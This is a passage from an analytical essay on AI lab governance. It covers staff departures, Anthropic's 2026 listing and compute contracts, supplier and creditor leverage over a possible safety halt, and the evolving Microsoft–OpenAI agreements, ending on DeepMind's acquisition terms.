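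Inflection is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on a company's stated purpose. It was a public benefit corporation that meant to build a personal AI for everyone. After the deal it turned to selling AI to businesses, while its founders built consumer products for Microsoft, an ordinary corporation. Inflection's charter still bound it, but most of the people who could have carried out its purpose had left. Character.AI also kept its legal identity but came to rely more on other firms' models instead of training its own.

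Regulators can treat such deals as mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as one. It allowed the deal because it saw little threat to competition, and a competition regulator has no mandate to examine what happens to a lab's mission.

### Labs that departing staff founded

People who dislike every available employer can start their own lab. Anthropic is the most successful example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that the company's founders were former OpenAI employees. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's research, left around the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, largely because they disagreed with how OpenAI was handling safety and commercial pressure. They took no model weights with them, and Anthropic has said that it finished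 training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022, about a year and a half after the company started.

That is one real-world estimate of how long an excellent team needs to catch up without the old lab's assets, but it dates from when starting a frontier lab cost less. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, whereas Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt campus today costs $41 billion. Newer founders have raised far more at the start. Murati's lab raised $2 billion before it had a product, and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. Even these sums would pay for only a small part of such a campus, so a founding team now depends on a compute supplier almost from the start.

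xAI went through the reverse. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, but it kept its data centres and could rent capacity to Anthropic. A lab that loses its researchers can still earn money from its machines if it owns them. One that rents its machines has only its existing models to sell.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's employees could always resign and keep their vested shares. Since the company listed in November 2026, they can also sell many of them without waiting for the company to arrange a sale. On the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At $88.30, the price two days later, those shares were worth about $28 billion. Split equally among 5,000 people, roughly twice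 the workforce Fore reported in August, that would be more than $5 million each, though actual holdings are surely much less equal.

Other shares remain under lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. Batches of 303 million to 353 million can be sold from 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February, and a further 1.7 billion soon after the company reports its annual results. These batches include shares held by outside investors and business partners as well as employees. An employee who leaves still loses unvested shares, but someone with $20 million in the bank may care much less about the next $5 million than they did before they had that money.

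Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on listing day, raised the possibility of a wave of departures. A few weeks of trading is too short a time to tell whether one will happen. Some resignations will probably come after bonus dates and lock-up releases, when leaving costs least, and many of the people who go will start companies or retire instead of joining a competitor. Their departures would hurt Anthropic's research but pose little threat to its board, since they would not be leaving as a group.

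The listing could make a safety halt easier, because employees who have already sold shares have less to lose if the price falls. They are freer to support a decision that lowers the price, and also freer to resign over a reckless one. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares that the board's decision had put at risk. Many employees at the newly listed company will have a similar incentive to protect the share price until the lock-ups end.

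Anthropic's leaders seem aware of the problem. Citing Axios, Fore writes that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for the sake of safety and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question is a weak test because applicants know which answer the company wants, and some spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

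### When one resignation matters

Losing one researcher reduces what a large lab can build only if that person alone understands a system in the middle of a training run, or if others will follow. Google's deal with Character.AI brought back Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind most language models, and many news outlets reported that he was the main reason for the price.

One person can have more effect by giving outsiders information. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose OpenAI's exit terms, and the company abandoned them within days. One resignation seldom changes a lab's policy, but these terms were embarrassing to defend and easy to drop. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives," and the statement drew attention far outside the industry (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*,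 2026). Such a warning can influence voters, legislators and investors, even though a lab can usually absorb the loss of the person who gave it.

Employees normally need to act as a group to change an expensive decision, such as whether to train or release a model. Vesting dates, pay and lawsuits affect employees individually, which makes it harder for them to form such a group. A licence-and-hire deal removes that obstacle by moving a chosen group to another company on the same day.

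When the people who care most about safety leave a lab, they also lose influence over it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the members most troubled by it often leave first, so it loses the people who would have complained loudest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and created a competitor with a stronger stated commitment to safety, but they had been gone for almost three years when OpenAI's board needed allies among the staff.

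## What compute suppliers can demand: Anthropic's contracts

In the earlier bargaining example, the only compute supplier received 65 of the 120 that it produced with the owner and the research team, because the other two could produce nothing without chips. Anthropic buys from several suppliers and has signed long contracts with most of them, so what each can demand depends on the contract terms, many of which are in Anthropic's prospectus.

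### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's final prospectus lists commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). About half of the total is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

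Some of these sums are firmer than others. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total on 2 November either came with a right to terminate or depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or permits. About $682 billion had no such terms. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), which excludes data-centre leases, classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's compute contracts as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable.

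| Supplier | Amount | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | The same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | The same, except for capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion over five years | A default can make much of it due at once |
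| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Nscale still has to find finance |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Anthropic may end it, because Lambda missed a deadline |

### Minimum payments

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

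These clauses mainly protect the suppliers, since a customer that has promised a minimum can't easily demand a lower price once the chips are in place. They also give the suppliers less reason to interfere in Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic's board withdrew a model for six months, the three clouds would still collect about $17 billion at the average rate.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A halt could therefore cut its income quickly while its largest bills stayed the same. This could influence the board even if no supplier made a threat.

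Suppliers have more to bargain over when Anthropic wants to grow, because they will decide whatever the contracts leave open. Anthropic also plans to buy capacity on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion but leaves this sum out of its table of commitments, because the amount depends on prices, delivery and how the providers deploy the chips.

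### Capacity that either side can end

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either party could end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The arrangement has since grown. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which is expected in December. The two agreements' initial periods end in January and March 2027. Either company can then give notice, so Anthropic could lose the first block of capacity by early April and the second by the end of May.

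SpaceXAI, which also trains a competing model, Grok, could demand a higher price or, in principle, a change in Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic would have three months to find other machines, and many of the likely replacements won't be ready. Broadcom's deliveries don't begin until 2027, and Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in conditional commitments after September 2027.

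However, SpaceX would find Anthropic hard to replace. One customer, which Bloomberg has reported to be Anthropic, accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than for capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it intends to replace the short-term compute with that capacity. Cape Fear Advisors therefore assumes that Anthropic would drop the SpaceXAI agreements first. If so, a threat by SpaceXAI to end them would matter less as each data centre opens elsewhere, and SpaceXAI would have the most leverage in the spring of 2027.

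### Finance that depends on growth

Suppliers have also offered Anthropic money on conditions that reward growth. In March 2026 Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion if Anthropic met certain conditions in its compute agreements and reached targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. Amazon promised up to $15 billion, paying $5 billion each time Anthropic reaches a milestone for compute capacity under the companies' commercial agreements. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the revenue targets and capacity figures are blacked out in the published exhibits.

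A long halt would reduce twelve-month revenue and could therefore cost Anthropic the money Google has yet to invest, though Google would gain no right to decide whether Anthropic sells a model. The loss would now be small relative to Anthropic's funds. Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, which left $10 billion still to draw. That is about 4% of the combined total of the $117 billion or so that Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales that week and the $131.9 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A lab with little cash would have to take the same conditions much more seriously.

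### Broadcom's several roles

Broadcom, a chip company that has worked with Google on several generations of TPUs, supplies Anthropic, lends to it and backs its debts. Anthropic has agreed to lease $125.2 billion of TPU capacity over five years. Broadcom will accept notes, which are promises to pay later, for up to $42 billion of the rent, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent and never receives cash for them. The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". The interest is added to the debt.

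Other investors pay for many of the chips. In October 2026 three banks and the investment firm Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the loans that rank first for repayment, according to its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Forkast reports that in a $35 billion deal of the same type in June, Broadcom covers the shortfall on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

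Broadcom's support seems to matter a lot to lenders. Semafor reported that Anthropic resisted showing its finances to potential buyers of $4.6 billion of notes that Broadcom did not back, and that some declined to invest as a result.

If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a very large customer and might also have to compensate the lenders. That makes a threat by Broadcom to ruin Anthropic hard to believe, but Broadcom does have a strong interest in Anthropic's sales. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to compute.

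### Guarantees and shares without votes

Google has helped Anthropic's landlords to borrow by guaranteeing Anthropic's rent. A developer that builds a data centre for a young company has to convince lenders that the tenant will keep paying rent for many years. TeraWulf is building a 401-megawatt campus in Kentucky for Anthropic under 20-year leases worth about $19 billion. Google will guarantee the rent until Anthropic earns an investment-grade credit rating, which means that rating agencies consider a default unlikely (Faisal, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, 2026). Google also agreed to guarantee Anthropic's leases from the Texas developer Nexus (MediaPost, *Google To Guarantee Billions For Anthropic's Lease Of Data Centers*, 2026).

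A guarantor doesn't normally decide how the tenant uses the building, but Google can refuse to guarantee Anthropic's next lease. That gives Google some influence over how fast Anthropic grows, at least until Anthropic has its own credit rating. Each guarantee Google has already signed gives Anthropic some influence over Google, since Google would owe the rent if Anthropic failed.

Suppliers also own much of Anthropic. After the share sales, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, in non-voting Class N shares. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally become voting Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. An unhappy supplier therefore can't vote its shares, but it can sell them to a buyer who usually can.

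The financing agreements also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. Each investor can waive its own cap, and Amazon's reported holding is already above 12%, so the caps restrain the investors less than their lack of votes does.

### Whether creditors gain control after a default

A supplier that lends to a lab might gain control if the lab couldn't pay. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992) why a founder and an investor might agree to this. In their model, the founder has no money and cares about something besides profit, such as keeping the project alive, while the investor cares only about money. Since they can't agree in advance on what to do in every situation, they can agree instead on who will decide, and make that depend on something a court can check, such as a missed payment.

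Suppose a project needs an investment of 80 (all numbers here are invented). Business later turns out good or bad with equal probability, and someone has to choose whether to continue the project or sell it. The investor gets all the money, and the founder values continuing at 40.

| | Money if they continue | Money if they sell | Better for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good business | 100 | 110 | Continue (140 against 110) |
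| Bad business | 20 | 90 | Sell (90 against 60) |

If the founder always decides, the investor has to pay the founder at least 40 to agree to a sale when business is bad, and so keeps at most 50. That brings the investor's average to at most 75, so nobody invests. If the investor always decides, the project ends even when business is good, because the founder has no money to offer for continuing. But if the founder decides when business is good and the investor decides when it is bad, the investor can expect 95, and each makes the choice that is better for the two of them combined. An ordinary loan works roughly like this, since borrowers run their own affairs while they keep up their payments.

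The people who control Anthropic are also supposed to care about something besides profit. On Aghion and Bolton's account, they could pursue that purpose at great cost as long as the company paid its bills. But if they halted a model for long enough to cause a default, creditors could end up deciding whether to sell it.

Anthropic's contracts only partly work this way. Certain defaults on the Broadcom lease could make a large part of the remaining rent due immediately and limit the use of Broadcom's notes to pay it. Anthropic has also put cash for Broadcom's benefit into a restricted account. None of the terms that Reuters, Rijo and Zinner describe would let a creditor elect a director or order the release of a model. The owner of leased chips can usually take them back from a tenant that doesn't pay, but Anthropic would keep its model weights.

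Creditors could gain much more if the missed payments led to bankruptcy. In an American reorganisation, the existing managers usually keep running the company, but a judge must approve decisions outside the ordinary course of business. The company may have to sell assets, which could include the weights, and creditors often receive the new shares.

Anthropic is a long way from that. Its cash at the end of September plus the proceeds of the share sales would cover the following twelve months' commitments about three and a half times. But the payments grow, averaging more than $115 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. A halt in 2029 would therefore bring Anthropic much closer to default than a halt in 2027, unless revenue had grown as well.

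### One supplier or two

Suppose the earlier example has two suppliers, each with enough chips for everyone. A group with either supplier produces what it did before, and adding the second doesn't change that. The four parties can join in 24 orders, and a supplier adds something only if it joins before its competitor and after the owner or the team. Averaging what each party adds over all the orders gives each supplier 22.5, the team 47.5 and the owner 27.5. Competition lowers the suppliers' combined share by 20, and the team gains more of that than the owner does.

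The result reverses if neither supplier has enough chips alone and the lab needs both. Each of them can then stop all production.

| | One supplier | Two suppliers, either is enough | Two suppliers, both needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 20 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| Research team | 35 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Suppliers together | 65 | 45 | 85 |

Having many suppliers therefore protects a lab only if they have spare capacity. Anthropic doesn't seem to have much spare capacity. The analyst Nick Patience cites a November 2026 survey in which usage limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT. Anthropic could lose any one supplier and still train and sell models, but it would have to serve fewer customers, which puts it somewhere between the last two columns.

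The example also leaves out differences between chips. Google rents out TPUs, Amazon has its own Trainium chips, and SpaceXAI's capacity uses Nvidia's. Engineers have to adapt software to each kind before it runs well. Anthropic has already done much of this work because it runs Claude on all three, but the work continues. In a September 2025 account of several faults in Claude, the company explained that each kind of hardware needed its own optimisations, and at least one of the faults came from software for TPUs.

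In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, examined how hard it is for AI developers to switch cloud providers. Its staff used compulsory orders to get information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained rights to equity and revenue, and some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received from the cloud companies on those companies' services. The partners also shared sensitive technical and financial information.

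The staff warned that such deals could make it more expensive for a developer to change suppliers and could give cloud companies information that their competitors lacked. They called these risks to watch and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. The report came out in January 2025, before Anthropic signed most of the contracts in its prospectus, so it is better evidence of how these partnerships began than of what Google or Amazon can demand now.

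### What suppliers would lose

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's contract with each supplier to that supplier's total annual revenue. The contract is worth about 23 times the revenue of Nscale, a young cloud company, 63% of SpaceX's and 39% of Broadcom's, but only 4.1% of the revenue of Google's parent Alphabet, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. The three big clouds could do without Anthropic's business and the smaller suppliers hardly could, so a threat to drop Anthropic is easier to believe from the big clouds.

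Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion at the end of September, more than twice what Anthropic must spend with it. That stake should do more to deter Amazon from threatening to cut off compute than from bargaining hard over prices. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion, Amazon's 14.6% share of the loss would be $146 million, leaving it $854 million ahead. A threat to cut off compute could frighten other shareholders and cost Amazon far more, because each 1% fall in Anthropic's value takes about $2.4 billion off its holding.

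Suppliers also compete for Anthropic's business. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares alongside the public offering, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity. The investor GIC notes that Claude is available on the three largest clouds. A cloud company that drove Anthropic away could therefore lose a product its competitors still offered.

Sometimes the lab can make demands too. Lambda, another smaller cloud company, missed a deadline for securing its building, so Anthropic may now end the $34.9 billion contract, or stay and ask for a better price.

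### Whether suppliers have used their leverage

There is no documented case of a compute supplier cutting off Anthropic, or delaying or repricing its capacity, to change what Anthropic does. Zinner says of the prospectus that suppliers' rights are on record, but their existence doesn't show that anyone has used them to apply pressure.

Compute capacity sometimes arrives late for ordinary reasons. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned, Sean reports. Anthropic has warned that if its suppliers have trouble raising money, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered."

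Cloud companies have cut off other customers over their conduct. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, in January 2021 because of posts that encouraged violence, and Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit had used them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Both companies were under heavy public pressure, and neither customer accounted for much of its supplier's revenue.

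Anthropic has used this kind of power over a customer of its own. In June 2025 it withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at a few days' notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute. A compute supplier that competes with Anthropic could reason the same way when its own chips run short.

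SpaceXAI's first initial period ends in January 2027. If SpaceXAI then gave notice, or obtained a higher price without supplying anything more, that would be the first public sign of a supplier using such a right against Anthropic. If the agreement simply continues, outsiders won't know whether SpaceXAI wanted the revenue or Anthropic conceded something in private.

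## Microsoft's rights over OpenAI compared with Google's ownership of DeepMind

Anthropic signed most of its compute contracts when several suppliers were already competing for its business. OpenAI began with one main supplier, Microsoft, and took seven years to win the right to buy compute from any other supplier and sell its products through them. Google DeepMind has no outside supplier to bargain with, because Google owns the lab, its models and the data centres. OpenAI could refuse Microsoft's proposed terms, but DeepMind's managers could only ask Google for better ones.

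### The agreements from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft have kept most of their contracts secret, so the table relies on their announcements and on press reports. Azure is Microsoft's cloud business. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

| | 2019 to 2023 | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
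|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may get new compute | Azure only | Elsewhere, if Microsoft declines to supply it | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Where developers can reach its models | Azure only | Azure only | Azure only, with a few exceptions | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence | Excludes AGI | Excludes AGI | Runs to 2032 and covers models after AGI | Runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive |
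| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board | An independent panel must confirm it | The answer no longer affects payments |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, reportedly 20% | The same | The same, until the panel confirms AGI | The same rate to 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's stake | A capped share of profits | The same | About 27% | About 27% |
| Promised Azure purchases | Undisclosed | A large new commitment, amount undisclosed | A further $250 billion | No change announced |

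### Exclusivity in exchange for money

In 2019 OpenAI needed far more money for compute than donors were giving it. Elon Musk, its most prominent backer, had left the board the year before. Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to run its work on Azure and to make Microsoft its preferred partner for selling its technology. Microsoft had reason to hurry, because Kevin Scott, its technology chief, had warned Satya Nadella that June that the company was years behind Google in training large models.

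Microsoft then built a supercomputer for OpenAI, which would have been worth much less to Microsoft if OpenAI had taken its work to Amazon. Exclusivity protected Microsoft's investment but left OpenAI in a weaker position, much as General Motors' promise to Fisher had weakened General Motors, because a customer that isn't allowed to go elsewhere can't easily object to the price or a late delivery.

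Microsoft invested again in 2021 and added a reported $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (Lu, 2026) reports that Microsoft has committed $13 billion in all and had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026. ChatGPT was growing faster than OpenAI had planned, and OpenAI needed more computers to run it. Few companies other than Microsoft could have supplied them immediately, and the most obvious one, Google, was a competitor.

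OpenAI's board did keep the right to decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before then. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful systems under the nonprofit's control. It also let OpenAI threaten to declare AGI, which could end Microsoft's access to new models. But no court could easily check such a declaration, so neither company could be sure what the clause was worth. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a test of whether OpenAI's systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion.

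### First refusal on new compute

By late 2024 OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was willing to build. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told shareholders that Microsoft was not moving fast enough. On 21 January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and others. The same day, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another supplier only if Microsoft declined to provide the capacity.

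Microsoft gave up fairly little when it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal. Keeping exclusivity would have meant building everything OpenAI asked for or holding back a company whose revenue it shared. In return for the change, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure and agreed that developers could still reach its models only through Azure. A right of first refusal also tends to discourage other suppliers, because they may spend months preparing an offer and then lose the deal to Microsoft.

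OpenAI still turned to other suppliers for computing. It signed a contract with the cloud company CoreWeave in March 2025 that grew to $22.4 billion by September. It also began renting computing from Google and agreed to buy about $300 billion worth from Oracle over roughly five years.

### Microsoft's consent to the restructuring

The new contracts improved OpenAI's position as a buyer of compute, but in 2025 it also needed Microsoft's agreement to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Microsoft's investment gave it a say over that change. SoftBank could cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

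The negotiations became hostile. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI's executives had discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. The companies also disagreed about OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf, because the existing licence might have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology too.

In the agreement of 28 October 2025, Microsoft approved the restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal. Microsoft valued its stake at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the new company, in a statement that invest24 reproduces. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and covered models built after AGI, with safety guardrails. An independent panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board could no longer trigger the AGI clause alone.

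OpenAI therefore gained freedom to buy compute elsewhere, but in exchange for the restructuring it gave Microsoft a longer licence, agreed to a huge purchase and gave up its control of the AGI clause. OpenAI could replace Microsoft's chips with Oracle's, but it still needed Microsoft to approve the restructuring, so the number of suppliers was a poor guide to its bargaining power here.

### Amazon and the end of exclusivity

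OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon days after the October agreement. In February 2026 Amazon announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and a $50 billion investment in it, Lu reports. Amazon, the chip company Nvidia and SoftBank led the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI completed in March, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. These investors could replace Microsoft's money, and Amazon also had data centres and customers who wanted OpenAI's models. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* noted that enquiries about OpenAI's products on Amazon's cloud were growing rapidly.

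Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights were an obstacle to Amazon's plan to sell a new OpenAI product for building AI agents. The Financial Times reported in March that Microsoft was considering legal action over the plan. Microsoft's contract covered access to OpenAI's models, but whether it also covered a product that wrapped the models in other software was open to dispute. This gap in the contract resembles the second print run in Grossman and Hart's example, except that the companies disagreed about which of them had the right to decide.

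Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on 27 April that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud, though they would normally appear on Azure first (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In return for giving up exclusivity, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). That share had been 20%, according to Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*.

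OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue to 2030 at an unchanged 20%, up to an undisclosed cap, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The payments no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI, so OpenAI lost the last of a clause that might have ended them early, but it gained a limit on the total. Microsoft gained certainty about its income. Investors seem to have thought that Microsoft gave up more than it got, since its shares fell about 3% on the news while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly (The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*).

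Microsoft's alternatives had improved too. Lu notes that Microsoft had invested in Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, and that it released seven models of its own in June 2026.

### How far OpenAI still depends on Microsoft

Before the latest changes, much of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft. Zitron's report on OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts Microsoft's share at $17.2 billion, or 50.6% of total costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the share as "close to half", which is slightly too low.

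| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Total ($ billion) | To Microsoft ($ billion) | Microsoft's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | 6.05 | 81% |
| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| General and administrative | 1.57 | 0.04 | 3% |
| All costs | 34.0 | 17.2 | 51% |

Zitron believes the research figure mostly covers training models, but the split between headings is uncertain. Zitron's newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, had earlier reported from other documents that OpenAI spent $5.02 billion running its models on Azure in the first half of 2025 alone. That is hard to reconcile with the full-year figure of $6.05 billion unless OpenAI recorded some of the spending under another heading. The $17.2 billion total is more reliable because it doesn't depend on how OpenAI classified each payment.

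OpenAI's contracts for future compute are more spread out. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of them, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion, which leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion. Microsoft therefore has about a third of OpenAI's contracted spending, and Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon together have 94%. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of this spending OpenAI could avoid.

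OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have meanwhile risen. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which Lu estimates at about 70% of its AI revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it earned another $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of its total revenue. Carrying out a threat to stop supplying OpenAI would therefore cost Microsoft more than before, though OpenAI would still struggle to replace that much capacity quickly.

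### The licence after exclusivity

Microsoft can also run OpenAI's models itself, regardless of how much OpenAI pays it for compute. Extending the earlier bargaining example can separate the effect of competition between suppliers from the effect of the licence. With the same figures, a supplier with a licence can produce 60 alone or 120 with the team. An exclusive licence prevents the owner from using any other supplier, though the team could still leave and train a new model with another supplier.

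| | Owner | Team | Main supplier | Second supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, with a licence | 0 | 30 | 90 | none |
| Two suppliers, one with an exclusive licence | 0 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
| Two suppliers, one with a non-exclusive licence | 7.5 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| Two suppliers, no licence | 27.5 | 47.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

When a second supplier appears, the main supplier loses a third of its share, but only the team and the newcomer benefit. The legal owner gains nothing until exclusivity ends, and even then it gets much less than it would if nobody had a licence. The example exaggerates OpenAI's weakness, since OpenAI has the ChatGPT brand and more than a billion users, but it suggests why OpenAI kept fighting over exclusivity after it had found other places to buy chips.

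The licence matters for control as well as money. The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more on Azure, mainly to use OpenAI's models. Under the April terms, Microsoft would owe OpenAI no share of that revenue. OpenAI's reported annoyance suggests it can't simply forbid the sale.

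The same right could weaken a six-month halt. If OpenAI's directors withdrew a model from OpenAI's own customers, Microsoft might still be able to sell it on Azure. The companies' published terms mention no right for OpenAI to recall a model from Microsoft, though the full contract may include one. To stop a dangerous model, OpenAI's board would need either such a clause or Microsoft's cooperation. Oracle and Amazon could only demand payment for the computing capacity they rent to OpenAI, as far as their published contracts show.

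### Whether competition between suppliers freed OpenAI

The theory predicts that a lab will get better terms as its alternatives to a supplier improve. The order of events mostly fits, since OpenAI signed with Oracle before Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and Amazon invested before Microsoft gave up exclusivity. Each concession also matched the alternative OpenAI had gained. OpenAI won the freedom to buy compute elsewhere when it had found other sellers, and later the freedom to sell through other clouds when Amazon was ready to distribute its models.

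But Microsoft's early loosening of its terms at least partly led to OpenAI's new suppliers, since Oracle and SoftBank could join Stargate only because Microsoft allowed it. Microsoft may have loosened its terms because it did not want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for one customer that was losing money. If so, the new suppliers are a sign that Microsoft wanted to share the risk, and competition explains less of the change.

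Regulators gave Microsoft another reason to give up some of its rights over OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year considering whether the partnership amounted to a merger. In March 2025, taking the looser compute terms into account, it decided that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but did not control it. But fear of a competition case can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft kept its exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models for another year and gave it up only after Amazon had invested.

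OpenAI's growth probably mattered most. Oracle and Amazon wanted its business because hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT. A small lab with the same legal rights would have attracted fewer suppliers and got less from Microsoft.

### DeepMind's attempts to win independence

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before Google bought the London company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook also wanted to buy it. The founders asked for a ban on military use of their technology and an ethics board to oversee it, and Google agreed to both.

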